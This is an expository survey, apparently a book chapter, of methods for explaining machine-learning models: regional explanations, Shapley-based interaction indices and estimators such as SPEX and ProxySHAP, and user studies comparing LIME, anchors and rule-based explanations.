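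Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three formulas that switch between regions. For each instance, they took the k features active in its region and calculated what share of them were among a method's k highest-ranked features. The table shows the average share, which they call the true-positive rate. "Global LOCO" uses the same scores averaged over all instances.

| Formula inside each region | R-LOCO | R-LOCO, given the true regions | Shapley values | LIME | Global LOCO |
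|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (the switching model) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Additive but curved | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Products of two features | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

R-LOCO found nearly all the active features in the switching model, but only two thirds of them when the regions themselves contained interactions. Most of this loss came from the grouping, since the score was still 0.94 with the true regions. Using too many groups did little harm, as the score for the switching model stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 with 2 to 20 groups from another clustering algorithm.

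### What the R-LOCO test counts as correct

This test favours R-LOCO because it counts a feature as important if it has a non-zero coefficient in the region, however little it contributes to the particular prediction. If x₁ is 0.01 and x₆ is negative, feature 1 contributes only 0.01 to the output, but the test still counts it as an error if a method ranks the feature low for that instance. R-LOCO avoids this error because it gives feature 1 the same score throughout the group, whether x₁ is 0.01 or 0.9.

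Amoukou and Brunel also left out feature 6, reasoning that a feature that defines the regions could count as globally important. But feature 6 determines which formula applies, and it has the largest absolute Shapley value in the example above.

The rate of 0.41 for Shapley values is also lower than the theory suggests. When x₆ is negative, the weights of features 1 and 2 are ¾ of their values, and the weights of features 3 and 4 are ¼ of theirs. If instances are drawn at random and feature 6 is left out, the two features with the largest exact weights should include about 80% of the active features on average. The theorem shows that inactive features can outrank active ones, but this should be uncommon in this model. The choice of instances or errors in estimating the weights may have lowered the reported rate.

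Amoukou and Brunel also tested boosted-tree models on real data about diabetes and California house prices. They set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it was best at identifying the top three features, and FD-Trees were slightly better for the rest. This comparison does not require a known formula, but it measures lost accuracy, as R-LOCO's scores do.

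### When the sign switches

R-LOCO's scores show how much worse the predictions would be without a feature, but not whether the feature raises or lowers the output. This matters most when one feature reverses the effect of another, as "not" does in "not bad" and "not good".

Amoukou and Brunel give a counterexample of this kind, in which the output is x₂ if x₁ ≥ 0 and −x₂ if x₁ < 0. If either feature is removed, the output averages zero given the other, so the best prediction is always 0 and the squared error is x₂². The two features' importance scores are therefore identical on both sides of x₁ = 0, and R-LOCO cannot separate the regions.

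They suggest adding the signed difference between the predictions with and without each feature. However, this does not solve the problem when x₂ takes both signs. For example, the instances (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) lie in different regions, but both have an output of −0.5. Leaving out either feature changes both predictions to 0, so all their scores are still the same. REPID would separate the two regions, because the ICE curves for x₂ have a slope of 1 on one side and −1 on the other. Methods that compare curves are therefore a better choice than R-LOCO for explaining why a weight changes sign.

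### Smooth interactions need more regions

All of these methods work best when an effect changes abruptly. A single split turns the switching model into two additive ones, but no finite number of splits can make 3x₁x₂ additive within every region when both features vary continuously.

If both features are uniform between −1 and 1, dividing the range of x₂ into K equal parts leaves 1/K² of the interaction's variance, which is 25% for two regions and about 6% for four. With four regions, the slope of x₁ still varies from 1.5 to 3 in the region where x₂ is highest. Two regions are enough if the user only needs the sign of the slope, which is negative when x₂ is below 0 and positive when it is above.

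Splitting the input space produces too many regions when a model contains several smooth interactions. For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆, dividing one feature of each pair into four parts gives 4³ = 64 regions. In such cases, plotting each pair as a heatmap, as in the bike-rental example, is better than splitting.

Even a small tree takes some effort to read, since ten features and eight regions produce 80 curves. When a tree splits on the plotted feature itself, the curves on either side of the split may not meet. Laberge and colleagues warn that these jumps come from the change of region and do not mean that the model's output jumps there.

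### Unstable splits and small samples

The trees add one split at a time and never revise it. In the earlier model x₁x₂x₃, neither x₂ nor x₃ alone separates the rising ICE curves for x₁ from the falling ones. A first split on either feature would bring no improvement, so REPID might stop, although splitting on both would separate the curves perfectly.

Correlated features can also lead to the wrong split. The GADGET experiments used a model in which the slope of x₁ was 3 or −3, depending on the sign of x₃. When the correlation between x₁ and x₃ was 0.7 or lower, every version of GADGET split on x₃ first. At 0.9, with a neural network as the model, the version based on partial dependence did so in only 21 of 30 runs. This version relied partly on the network's outputs for implausible combinations of feature values. The version based on ALE split on x₃ first in every run, so it is safer when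 features are strongly correlated.

Later splits tend to be less reliable than the first one. In the bike-rental experiments by Laberge and colleagues, all the trees split first on working days, but their later splits differed. An instance near a later boundary might therefore get a different explanation if someone repeated the analysis.

Memory limits how much data the trees can use. FD-Trees and GRANITE store an output for every pair of instances and every feature, so storage grows with the square of the sample size. With ten features and 8 bytes per number, 1,000 instances need 80 megabytes, and 100,000 need 800 gigabytes. Laberge and colleagues used samples of 600 instances, and Herbinger and colleagues 1,000. With 1,000 instances and a minimum of 20 per region, a group that makes up less than 2% of the data will usually be too small to get its own region, even if the model behaves differently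 on it. Users can regrow the tree on several other samples and rely only on the splits that recur.

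## How can an interaction be given a weight of its own?

Regional explanations avoid interactions by dividing up the input space. Another approach keeps one list of weights per prediction and adds entries for groups of features. For the toy sentiment score of "not bad", the weights are −1 for "bad", 0 for "not" and +2 for the pair. The Shapley values, 0 for "bad" and 1 for "not", combined each word's own effect with half of the pair's.

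### Discrete derivatives and pure interactions

The discrete derivative measures what a group of features S adds jointly when the features in another set T are already present. For two features i and j, it is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {j})] − [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

The first bracket is what feature i adds when j is present, and the second is what it adds when j is absent. For a group of any size, the formula is

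Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L),

where the sum runs over every subset L of S, including the empty set. For three features, this is how much the interaction between two of them changes when the third is added.

The pure interaction from functional ANOVA is the discrete derivative when all other features are absent, m(S) = Δ_S(∅). The table shows the calculation for the two running examples.

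| Group | "not bad" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| The adjective | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Both words | [1 − (−1)] − [0 − 0] = 2 | [−1 − 1] − [0 − 0] = −2 |

"Not" now has the same weight in both texts, and the pair weights show why its Shapley value changed from 1 to −1. A pure interaction depends only on the values of the features in its group, because the calculation masks all the others. In tabular data, two applicants with the same age and income therefore get the same weights for age, for income and for the pair, whatever their other features are.

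Whether two features interact can depend on a third. For the model x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with 0 as the baseline, v is 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. The discrete derivative of features 1 and 2 is 0 when feature 3 is absent and 1 when it is present. A single number for this pair can therefore only reflect one of these cases or an average of the two.

### Why the list needs a limit

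A model with 20 features has more than a million groups of features, and a text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ groups of words. An interaction index reduces the number of weights by giving them only to groups of at most k features and dividing the larger interactions among those groups. With 20 features and k = 2, there are 210 weights. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that Shapley interactions range from the ordinary Shapley value at k = 1 to the full set of pure interactions when k is the number of features.

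The four common indices are all linear (the weights for a sum of two models are the sums of their weights) and symmetric (interchangeable features get equal weights). They also give zero weight to any group that contains a feature with no effect. They differ in how they divide the larger interactions.

The Shapley interaction index averages the discrete derivative over different sets T. To draw a set, we treat the group S as a single player, put it in random order with the other features, and let T be the features that come before it. The result is

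I(S) = Σ m(R) / (|R| − |S| + 1),

where the sum runs over every group R that contains S, including S itself. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, list further axioms that this index satisfies, but it lacks the efficiency property of the Shapley value, which requires the weights to add up to the prediction minus v(∅). For "not bad", it gives 1 to "not", 0 to "bad" and 2 to the pair. The total is 3, although the score is only 1.

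The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg, where n is the highest order shown, correct this. They keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and adjust the smaller ones so that the total is right. At order 2, each feature's weight is its Shapley value minus half the index of each pair that contains it. For "not bad", this gives 0, −1 and 2 again.

The Shapley–Taylor index gives every group of fewer than k features its pure interaction, with no higher-order effects mixed in. A group of exactly k features gets its own pure interaction plus an equal share of the pure interaction of each larger group that contains it. The index is also efficient.

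Faith-Shap fits all the weights together so that they predict v as well as possible across all sets of features. It uses the least-squares weighting of Kernel SHAP, so it is also efficient. At order 1, it equals the Shapley value.

### Why the indices disagree

The only pure interaction in the model x₁x₂x₃ involves all three features and has a value of 1. An index of order 2 has entries only for single features and pairs, so it has to express this interaction through them.

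| Index, order 2 | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley–Taylor divides the interaction equally among the three pairs. The n-Shapley value of each single feature is its Shapley value of 1/3 minus half of each of its two pair weights, which gives −1/6. Faith-Shap gives the same values as n-Shapley here, but not in general. For a product of four features, each pair gets 1/3 as an n-Shapley value and 3/10 under Faith-Shap.

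Adding feature 1 never lowers the output in this model, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise from its weight of −1/6. The negative weights only compensate for the pair weights, which add up to 3/2. Shapley–Taylor is safer for someone who wants to know what each feature does by itself.

Faith-Shap is better for predicting the output when some features are absent. We make such a prediction by adding the weights of every group whose features are all present.

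| Features present | True output | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three sets have one feature and three have two, so the squared errors add up to 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap.

If a model has no interactions above order 2, the three efficient indices all equal the pure interactions. Disagreement among them therefore means that the model has a larger interaction, and the user can raise the order. At order 3, all three give 1 to the group of three and 0 to everything else.

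The choice of index can also matter when people use the weights to build another model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compares indices for choosing which interactions to include in an otherwise additive model. With five interactions in regression tasks, pure interactions, Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor had average ranks between 3.7 and 3.9 (lower is better), while the Shapley interaction index had an average rank of 4.9. With one interaction, the average ranks of all four were between 1.6 and 1.8.

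### Which feature changes the other's weight?

A pair weight has no direction. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) add one in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* by applying the Shapley value a second time, to a feature's weight instead of the model's output. They keep that feature present, add the others in random order, and record how much each addition changes that feature's weight.

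If "bad" is the only word present, its weight is −1. Adding "not" raises this weight to 0, so "not" contributes +1 to the weight of "bad". Adding "not" to "good" lowers the weight of "good" from 1 to 0, so "not" contributes −1. A feature's weight differs between two instances because of these contributions from other features.

When the underlying weights are Shapley values, each feature in a pair contributes the same amount to the other's weight, and the two contributions add up to the Shapley–Taylor weight. Other methods can give unequal contributions. For the term x₁x₂² with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives one third of the term to feature 1 and two thirds to feature 2. Each weight would be zero if the other feature were absent, so feature 2 contributes one third of the term to feature 1's weight, and feature 1 contributes two thirds to feature 2's.

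Baniecki and colleagues also prove that a feature's ordinary Shapley value can be recovered from its own weight and its pair weights. In x₁x₂x₃, adding half of each of a feature's pair weights to its own weight gives 0 + 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor and −1/6 + 1/2 for the n-Shapley values, both of which equal the ordinary value of 1/3.

### Exact values for tree models

Computing any index requires v for all 2ᵈ sets of features, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) lists model types with such shortcuts, including decision trees, linear models and some graph neural networks.

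For decision trees, the shortcut is to treat each path to a leaf separately, as in the program by Wettenstein and colleagues. For example, a tree that scores "not bad" could check first for "bad" and then, if it is present, for "not". The leaf for "bad" without "not" has the value −1 and contributes −b(1 − n), or −b + nb. The leaf for both words has the value 1 and contributes nb. The leaf for texts without "bad" contributes 0. The sum is −b + 2nb, which contains the two non-zero pure interactions. A program can do the same for thousands of leaves, and it can skip any group of features that never occur together on one path.

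The best-known exact weights for trees are SHAP interaction values, which are the n-Shapley values of order 2. The standard software returns them as a square table and divides each pair's weight equally between two cells:

| | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | 1 |
| "bad" | 1 | −1 |

Each row adds up to its word's Shapley value, and the diagonal contains the weights of the single words. The entry for a pair is half of its full interaction of 2.

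### Estimating interactions from samples

For other models, programs estimate the weights from a sample of masked inputs. The open-source package shapiq collects many of these estimators. One, SHAP-IQ, uses each queried output in the estimate of every interaction. For a pair, it corrects each output for the probability of drawing its mask, then adds the outputs with both features or neither present and subtracts those with only one.

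This is fast but noisy, because large outputs have to cancel almost exactly to leave a small interaction. Thies and colleagues show that, for a group of s features (s ≥ 2) out of d, the upper limit on the variance is proportional to d^(s − 1) divided by the number of samples. With 100 features, going from pairs to groups of three multiplies this limit by 100. Another estimator, KernelSHAP-IQ, fits a regression with a coefficient for every group. It is more accurate but needs many samples, because the number of coefficients grows quickly.

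ProxySHAP, the method that Thies and colleagues propose, replaces the model with one whose interactions are easy to calculate:

1. Draw a sample of masks and query the model on each masked input.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from the mask.
3. Calculate the trees' interactions exactly, leaf by leaf.
4. Optionally, estimate the interactions in the trees' errors with SHAP-IQ's sampling formula, and add them.

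The last step works because the indices are linear, so the model's interactions equal those of the trees plus those of the errors. The step also makes the result exact when the sample contains every mask. But sampling noise can outweigh the improvement, so Thies and colleagues recommend this correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

In a comparison with earlier methods on 54 datasets of tables, images, texts and graphs, ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large samples, often by a factor of ten or more. It also worked with over 1,000 features. Many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which favours ProxySHAP because it is also based on trees, but it kept its advantage on neural networks.

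One test used CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a caption matches a picture. There were 60 to 72 features, each a word or an image patch, and the sample sizes ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 queries. ProxySHAP gave better explanations than the regression method developed for this task. Correcting for the trees' errors made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the results.

### SPEX

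Even a second-order index needs about half a million weights for a 1,000-word text, and such a text has more than 8 trillion groups of five words. In *SPEX* (short for "Spectral Explainer"), Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid listing all the groups by assuming that only a few interactions are strong and that these involve few features. In one of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one weight per word give positive weights to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negative.

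SPEX describes the model's outputs on masked texts with a Fourier transform, which here means

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ R| F(R),

where the sum runs over all groups R. Each group's coefficient F(R) counts with a plus sign if an even number of its words are present, and with a minus sign if the number is odd. For "not bad", the coefficients are −½ for "not", ½ for the pair, and 0 for "bad" and the empty group. With both words present, the score is −(−½) + ½ = 1, as it should be.

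We can compute the pure interaction of a group S from the Fourier coefficients by adding the coefficients of all the groups that contain S and multiplying the sum by (−2)^|S|. For the pair, this gives 4 × ½ = 2. For "bad", it gives −2 × (0 + ½) = −1.

SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients because they are less sensitive to noise than pure interactions. A pure interaction among five words is computed by adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors, its error is almost six times as large as the error in a single output. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all outputs, so the errors largely cancel.

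The search works as follows.

1. Choose a few hundred masks with a regular structure. The Fourier transform of their outputs gives a few hundred sums, each of which combines many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the queries after switching certain words from present to absent, or the reverse, in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words.
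3. Use the pattern of sign changes to identify the group. In "not bad", switching "not" reverses the coefficients of both "not" and the pair, while switching "bad" reverses only that of the pair.
4. Subtract the identified coefficients from the other sums. This may leave further sums with only one large coefficient, so repeat until there is nothing more to find.

Switching one word at a time would require 1,000 repetitions for a 1,000-word text. SPEX instead chooses the switches with an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communications. About 50 repetitions are then enough to identify groups of up to five words, even if the smaller coefficients distort a few of the signs. In the main experiments, SPEX used about 43,000 model queries for texts of 1,000 to 2,000 words.

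### How much SPEX improves on single weights

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify 160 film reviews as positive or negative. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about passages of text from DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The features were words in the film reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA.

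They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks of the same text. The table shows the average R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average output. "Best full index" is the most accurate of the indices that estimate a weight for every group up to their order, if any was feasible.

| Data and number of features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Best full index |
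|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |

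SPEX beat LIME throughout, by the widest margin on short question-answering texts. On short inputs, it did about as well as the best full index. SHAP's very low scores are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because Shapley values only have to add up to the output for the complete text.

The test's random masks remove about half of the words, so nearly every test text made from a 1,000-word review is missing between 450 and 550 words. A high R² on such texts does not guarantee accurate predictions for small edits to the original.

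An experiment with a modified trolley problem is closer to ordinary use. The puzzle describes a runaway trolley heading away from five people, and the model must decide whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly answered "False" 92% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative weights to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever".

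Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, checked this by rewording the puzzle. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is good evidence that the interaction contains useful information the single weights lacked. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would further test whether all four words are necessary.

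### ProxySPEX

Running tens of thousands of queries on a large model takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this number about tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of words has a large Fourier coefficient, its subgroups usually do too. In film reviews and image captions, they took the groups with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time, and found that over 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest coefficients.

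Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier transform itself. An output that changes only when three words are all present has one pure interaction but eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three words. The hierarchy is still useful because boosted trees learn such patterns well from few examples.

ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks, trains boosted trees on the outputs, calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, and keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The later ProxySHAP uses the same approach, but it calculates interactions from the trees more efficiently and can correct for the trees' errors.

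Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer texts from the same three datasets, with 64 to 512 features, and on 50 pictures with captions. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than the lasso, which gives one weight per feature. The lasso stopped improving as the number of queries grew, because it has no terms for interactions. Including the time to train the trees, ProxySPEX ran three times as fast as SPEX on the reviews and five times as fast on the captions.

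The method works less well when a strong interaction has no strong subgroups. In simulations with ten random groups of five features and no smaller effects, the boosted trees performed poorly. Regional trees can miss a three-way interaction in much the same way.

### Newer language models

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) later tested whether a few strong interactions also dominate in newer models. It examined open models, including Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4, using 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset. In every model, most interactions were negligible. These models have at most about 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with the strongest current systems.

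Even if the interactions are few, they may not be stable. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open language models on multiple-choice questions. They made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and compared the strong interactions before and after. They counted an interaction as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

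In one question, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. After the change to "ANSWERS", it switched from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable. The arithmetic probably explains part of this. A pure interaction among four words adds and subtracts 16 outputs, so if each output shifts independently by about 0.1, the interaction shifts by about 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for a pair. Fine-tuning, larger models and examples in the prompt each made interactions more stable, mainly those among few words. A user can check an important interaction by recalculating it with a slightly different prompt.

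### Masked text is not normal text

Pure interactions depend heavily on a model's outputs for unnatural inputs. The pure interaction between two words in a 20-word review is calculated by comparing the outputs for texts in which at least 18 words are masked. SPEX replaces each masked word with a placeholder for unknown words, and the model's training data may have included few such texts. The resulting weights describe the model's real outputs, but for texts unlike those people write.

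For a particular pair, we can instead leave all the other words in place, which requires only four outputs. Fumagalli and colleagues describe this version of the discrete derivative, in which T contains every feature outside the group. We can also use ordinary words as replacements, as in "The film is not bad", "The film is bad", "The film is not long" and "The film is long". Comparing these measures the interaction between "not" and "bad" relative to a neutral adjective, and all four sentences are natural.

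A pair's interaction when all other features are present can differ from its pure interaction. In x₁x₂x₃, every pair has a pure interaction of 0, but an interaction of 1 when the third feature is present. The measure with all other features present is more relevant to someone who wants to know how a small edit would change this prediction, but less suitable for finding unknown interactions, since the user has to choose the pair first.

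### Long lists

A list of 200 coefficients is short compared with the number of possible interactions, but it is still long for a person to read. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single weights and call for better ways to display them. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, the strongest 3% of interactions were enough to reproduce the outputs closely. For the question about eggs, which has 13 words including the options, that is about 490 interactions.

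We can answer many questions with only a small part of the list. To explain why "not" has different weights in two texts, we need only the interactions that contain "not". The software can keep the full set of coefficients and use it to find which words to mask for the largest change in the output. In ProxySPEX's tests, masking words chosen this way changed the output more than masking words chosen by their individual weights.

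### Interactions and the model's internal mechanism

Interactions between inputs describe what a model computes, but not how. One program could calculate the toy sentiment score by subtracting b from g and reversing the sign if "not" is present. Another could look up the score in a table of all eight combinations. Both programs give the same output for every text, so their interactions are also the same.

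Qin and colleagues describe interactions as a model's detailed inference patterns. They support this with a theorem that the interactions reproduce the output for every masked version of a text. However, the theorem holds for any function, because there are as many adjustable weights as outputs to match. A small share of the interactions is nearly enough to reproduce these outputs. This finding gives some information about the models, but many different mechanisms could produce it.

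Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a first step that identifies which inputs matter before other methods study the mechanism. They also applied it inside a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using as features the model's attention heads, which are units that pass information between words. They masked a head by setting its output to zero, and v was the model's accuracy on history questions. In the early layers, the heads contributed mostly separately, while in later layers the interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger. When they used these results to choose which heads to remove, the model stayed more accurate than when they used the lasso.

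Interactions are not always necessary for such tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the heads that a similar Llama model uses for mathematics. A method that models only single effects performed about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, even though it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. ProxySPEX's own experiments used ten times as many evaluations, so the comparison may understate what ProxySPEX can do.

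## Which form of explanation helps people predict a model?

No form of explanation has reliably beaten the others at helping people predict what a model will do. Anchors did very well in the study that introduced them, but later studies did not confirm their advantage. In a large 2026 comparison of rules and weights, which worked better depended on the dataset. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers ran and scored the tests.

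### The prediction test

Participants see explanations of some of a model's outputs, then predict other outputs. In a forward test, they predict the output for a new input, such as another loan applicant. In a counterfactual test, they know the output for one input and predict the output after an edit to that input, such as replacing "bad" with "good".

The test inputs must differ from the explained ones, because some explanations reveal the model's prediction, as LIME does by displaying a predicted probability. Participants also need a round without explanations for comparison, since people can learn a lot about a model from examples alone.

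When participants may answer "I don't know", researchers have to report both how often the answers given are right (precision) and how often participants answer at all. Someone who answers 20 of 100 cases and gets 19 right has a precision of 95%, while someone who answers all 100 and gets 75 right has a precision of 75% but gives 56 more right answers and 24 more wrong ones. Which is better depends on how serious a mistake is. People can also trust or prefer an explanation without predicting any better with it, so researchers have to measure trust and preference separately from prediction.

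### Anchors and LIME in 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and re-arrest data, participants first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then two. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten random cases, answering only if they were very confident. Each participant used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. In a similar task, they then predicted 20 answers from a system that answers questions about pictures, before and after seeing an explanation.

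In the table, the column of right answers is the precision multiplied by the share answered, so it is approximate.

| Task | Explanations seen | Precision (%) | Answered (%) | Right answers per 100 cases | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 44 | 29.8 |
| | 1 LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 61 | 28.5 |
| | 1 anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 43 | 13.0 |
| | 2 LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 71 | 37.8 |
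| | 2 anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 54 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest | None | 83.1 | 63.5 | 53 | 35.7 |
| | 1 LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 54 | 24.6 |
| | 1 anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 24 | 14.4 |
| | 2 LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 46 | 24.4 |
| | 2 anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 43 | 19.2 |
| Picture 1 | None | 61.5 | 39.8 | 24 | 18.7 |
| | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 41 | 8.6 |
| | Anchor | 93.0 | 31.9 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Picture 2 | None | 68.4 | 30.8 | 21 | 13.9 |
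| | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 41 | 11.1 |
| | Anchor | 98.9 | 27.3 | 27 | 3.7 |

Participants answered faster with anchors than with LIME, and their precision with anchors was at least 93%, with one exception. With LIME, precision ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%. Participants answered far more cases with LIME, so they gave more right answers in every comparison, but usually many more wrong ones too. The main benefit of anchors was that people knew when not to answer. For the first picture, they gave about 30 wrong answers per 100 cases with LIME and two with anchors.

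About 13 people contributed to each result, so the exact figures are uncertain. The test cases were also random and the models were usually right, so participants could often predict a model correctly by guessing the true outcome.

### When people have to answer every case

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) changed both features of the test. Participants had to answer every case, and the model was wrong in half of the forward cases. In the counterfactual test, changing the input reversed the model's prediction half of the time.

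Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. The models classified film reviews and predicted income. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted the same outputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, the explanations of the original inputs stayed visible.

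Besides LIME and anchors, the study tested prototype explanations, decision-boundary explanations, and a composite of all four methods. A prototype explanation shows a similar stored example that determines the prediction. A decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The first two result columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

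| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

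Only two of the 20 effects, LIME on tabular data and prototypes in counterfactual tests, are statistically significant. Even if no explanation helped, we would expect about one significant result by chance. The study also doesn't show that LIME is better than anchors for tabular data, because the gap is about 6 points, with an uncertainty of roughly 12 either way.

### What a narrow rule is worth

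The same anchor can score very differently under the two scoring methods. Suppose an anchor covers 10% of the test cases with a precision of 97%, and people guess the rest with 60% accuracy. A participant who answers only the covered cases scores 97%. One who must answer every case scores 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.7%, which is less than 4 percentage points better than guessing every case.

Anchors can be especially unhelpful in counterfactual tests, because the change to the input may remove a word that the rule requires. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" instead, so the anchor no longer applied. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants saw explanations, and none of the methods had improved accuracy. Likewise, the anchor for "not bad" does not help a participant predict the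 output for "not good".

### Rules written by a language model

Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) also used income data in *MaNtLE*, but found the opposite result for LIME. MaNtLE is a language model that reads about ten examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs and writes a rule that fits them, with a degree of confidence. In the test, 23 crowd workers predicted the outputs of models with five features before and after seeing explanations.

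| Explanation | Predictions improved | Predictions got worse |
|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% |
| Anchors | 19% | 31% |
| LIME | 15% | 38% |

LIME and anchors made people's predictions worse more often than better. The 2020 study's results probably differed partly because its participants had a quantitative background and had passed a screening test on their explanation method. MaNtLE's rules describe several instances at once, whereas LIME and anchors start from one, so its advantage may not come from plain language itself.

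### Rules and weights for a whole model

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two forms under more similar conditions. Its 340 participants predicted neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Each participant saw a small decision tree, the coefficients of a linear formula, or a mixture of the two. The tree and the formula both agreed with the network on 90% of the cases used. The class names were hidden, so knowing about wine or mushrooms was little help.

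For mushrooms, participants predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly when shown the tree and 65.6% when shown the weights. Rawshan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the mushroom data is less linear. A tree can represent feature interactions, which a linear formula can't.

Rules were harder to remember than weights. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets, whereas hiding the weights made no significant difference. On the wine dataset, participants working from memory did better with weights, at 72.3%. This may be another reason anchors had little effect in Hase and Bansal's forward test, in which participants also had to remember what they had read.

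In another task, participants had to change one feature to reverse the network's prediction. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. People who used rules made smaller changes, probably just enough to cross a threshold in the tree, but the network's boundary could be elsewhere. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference.

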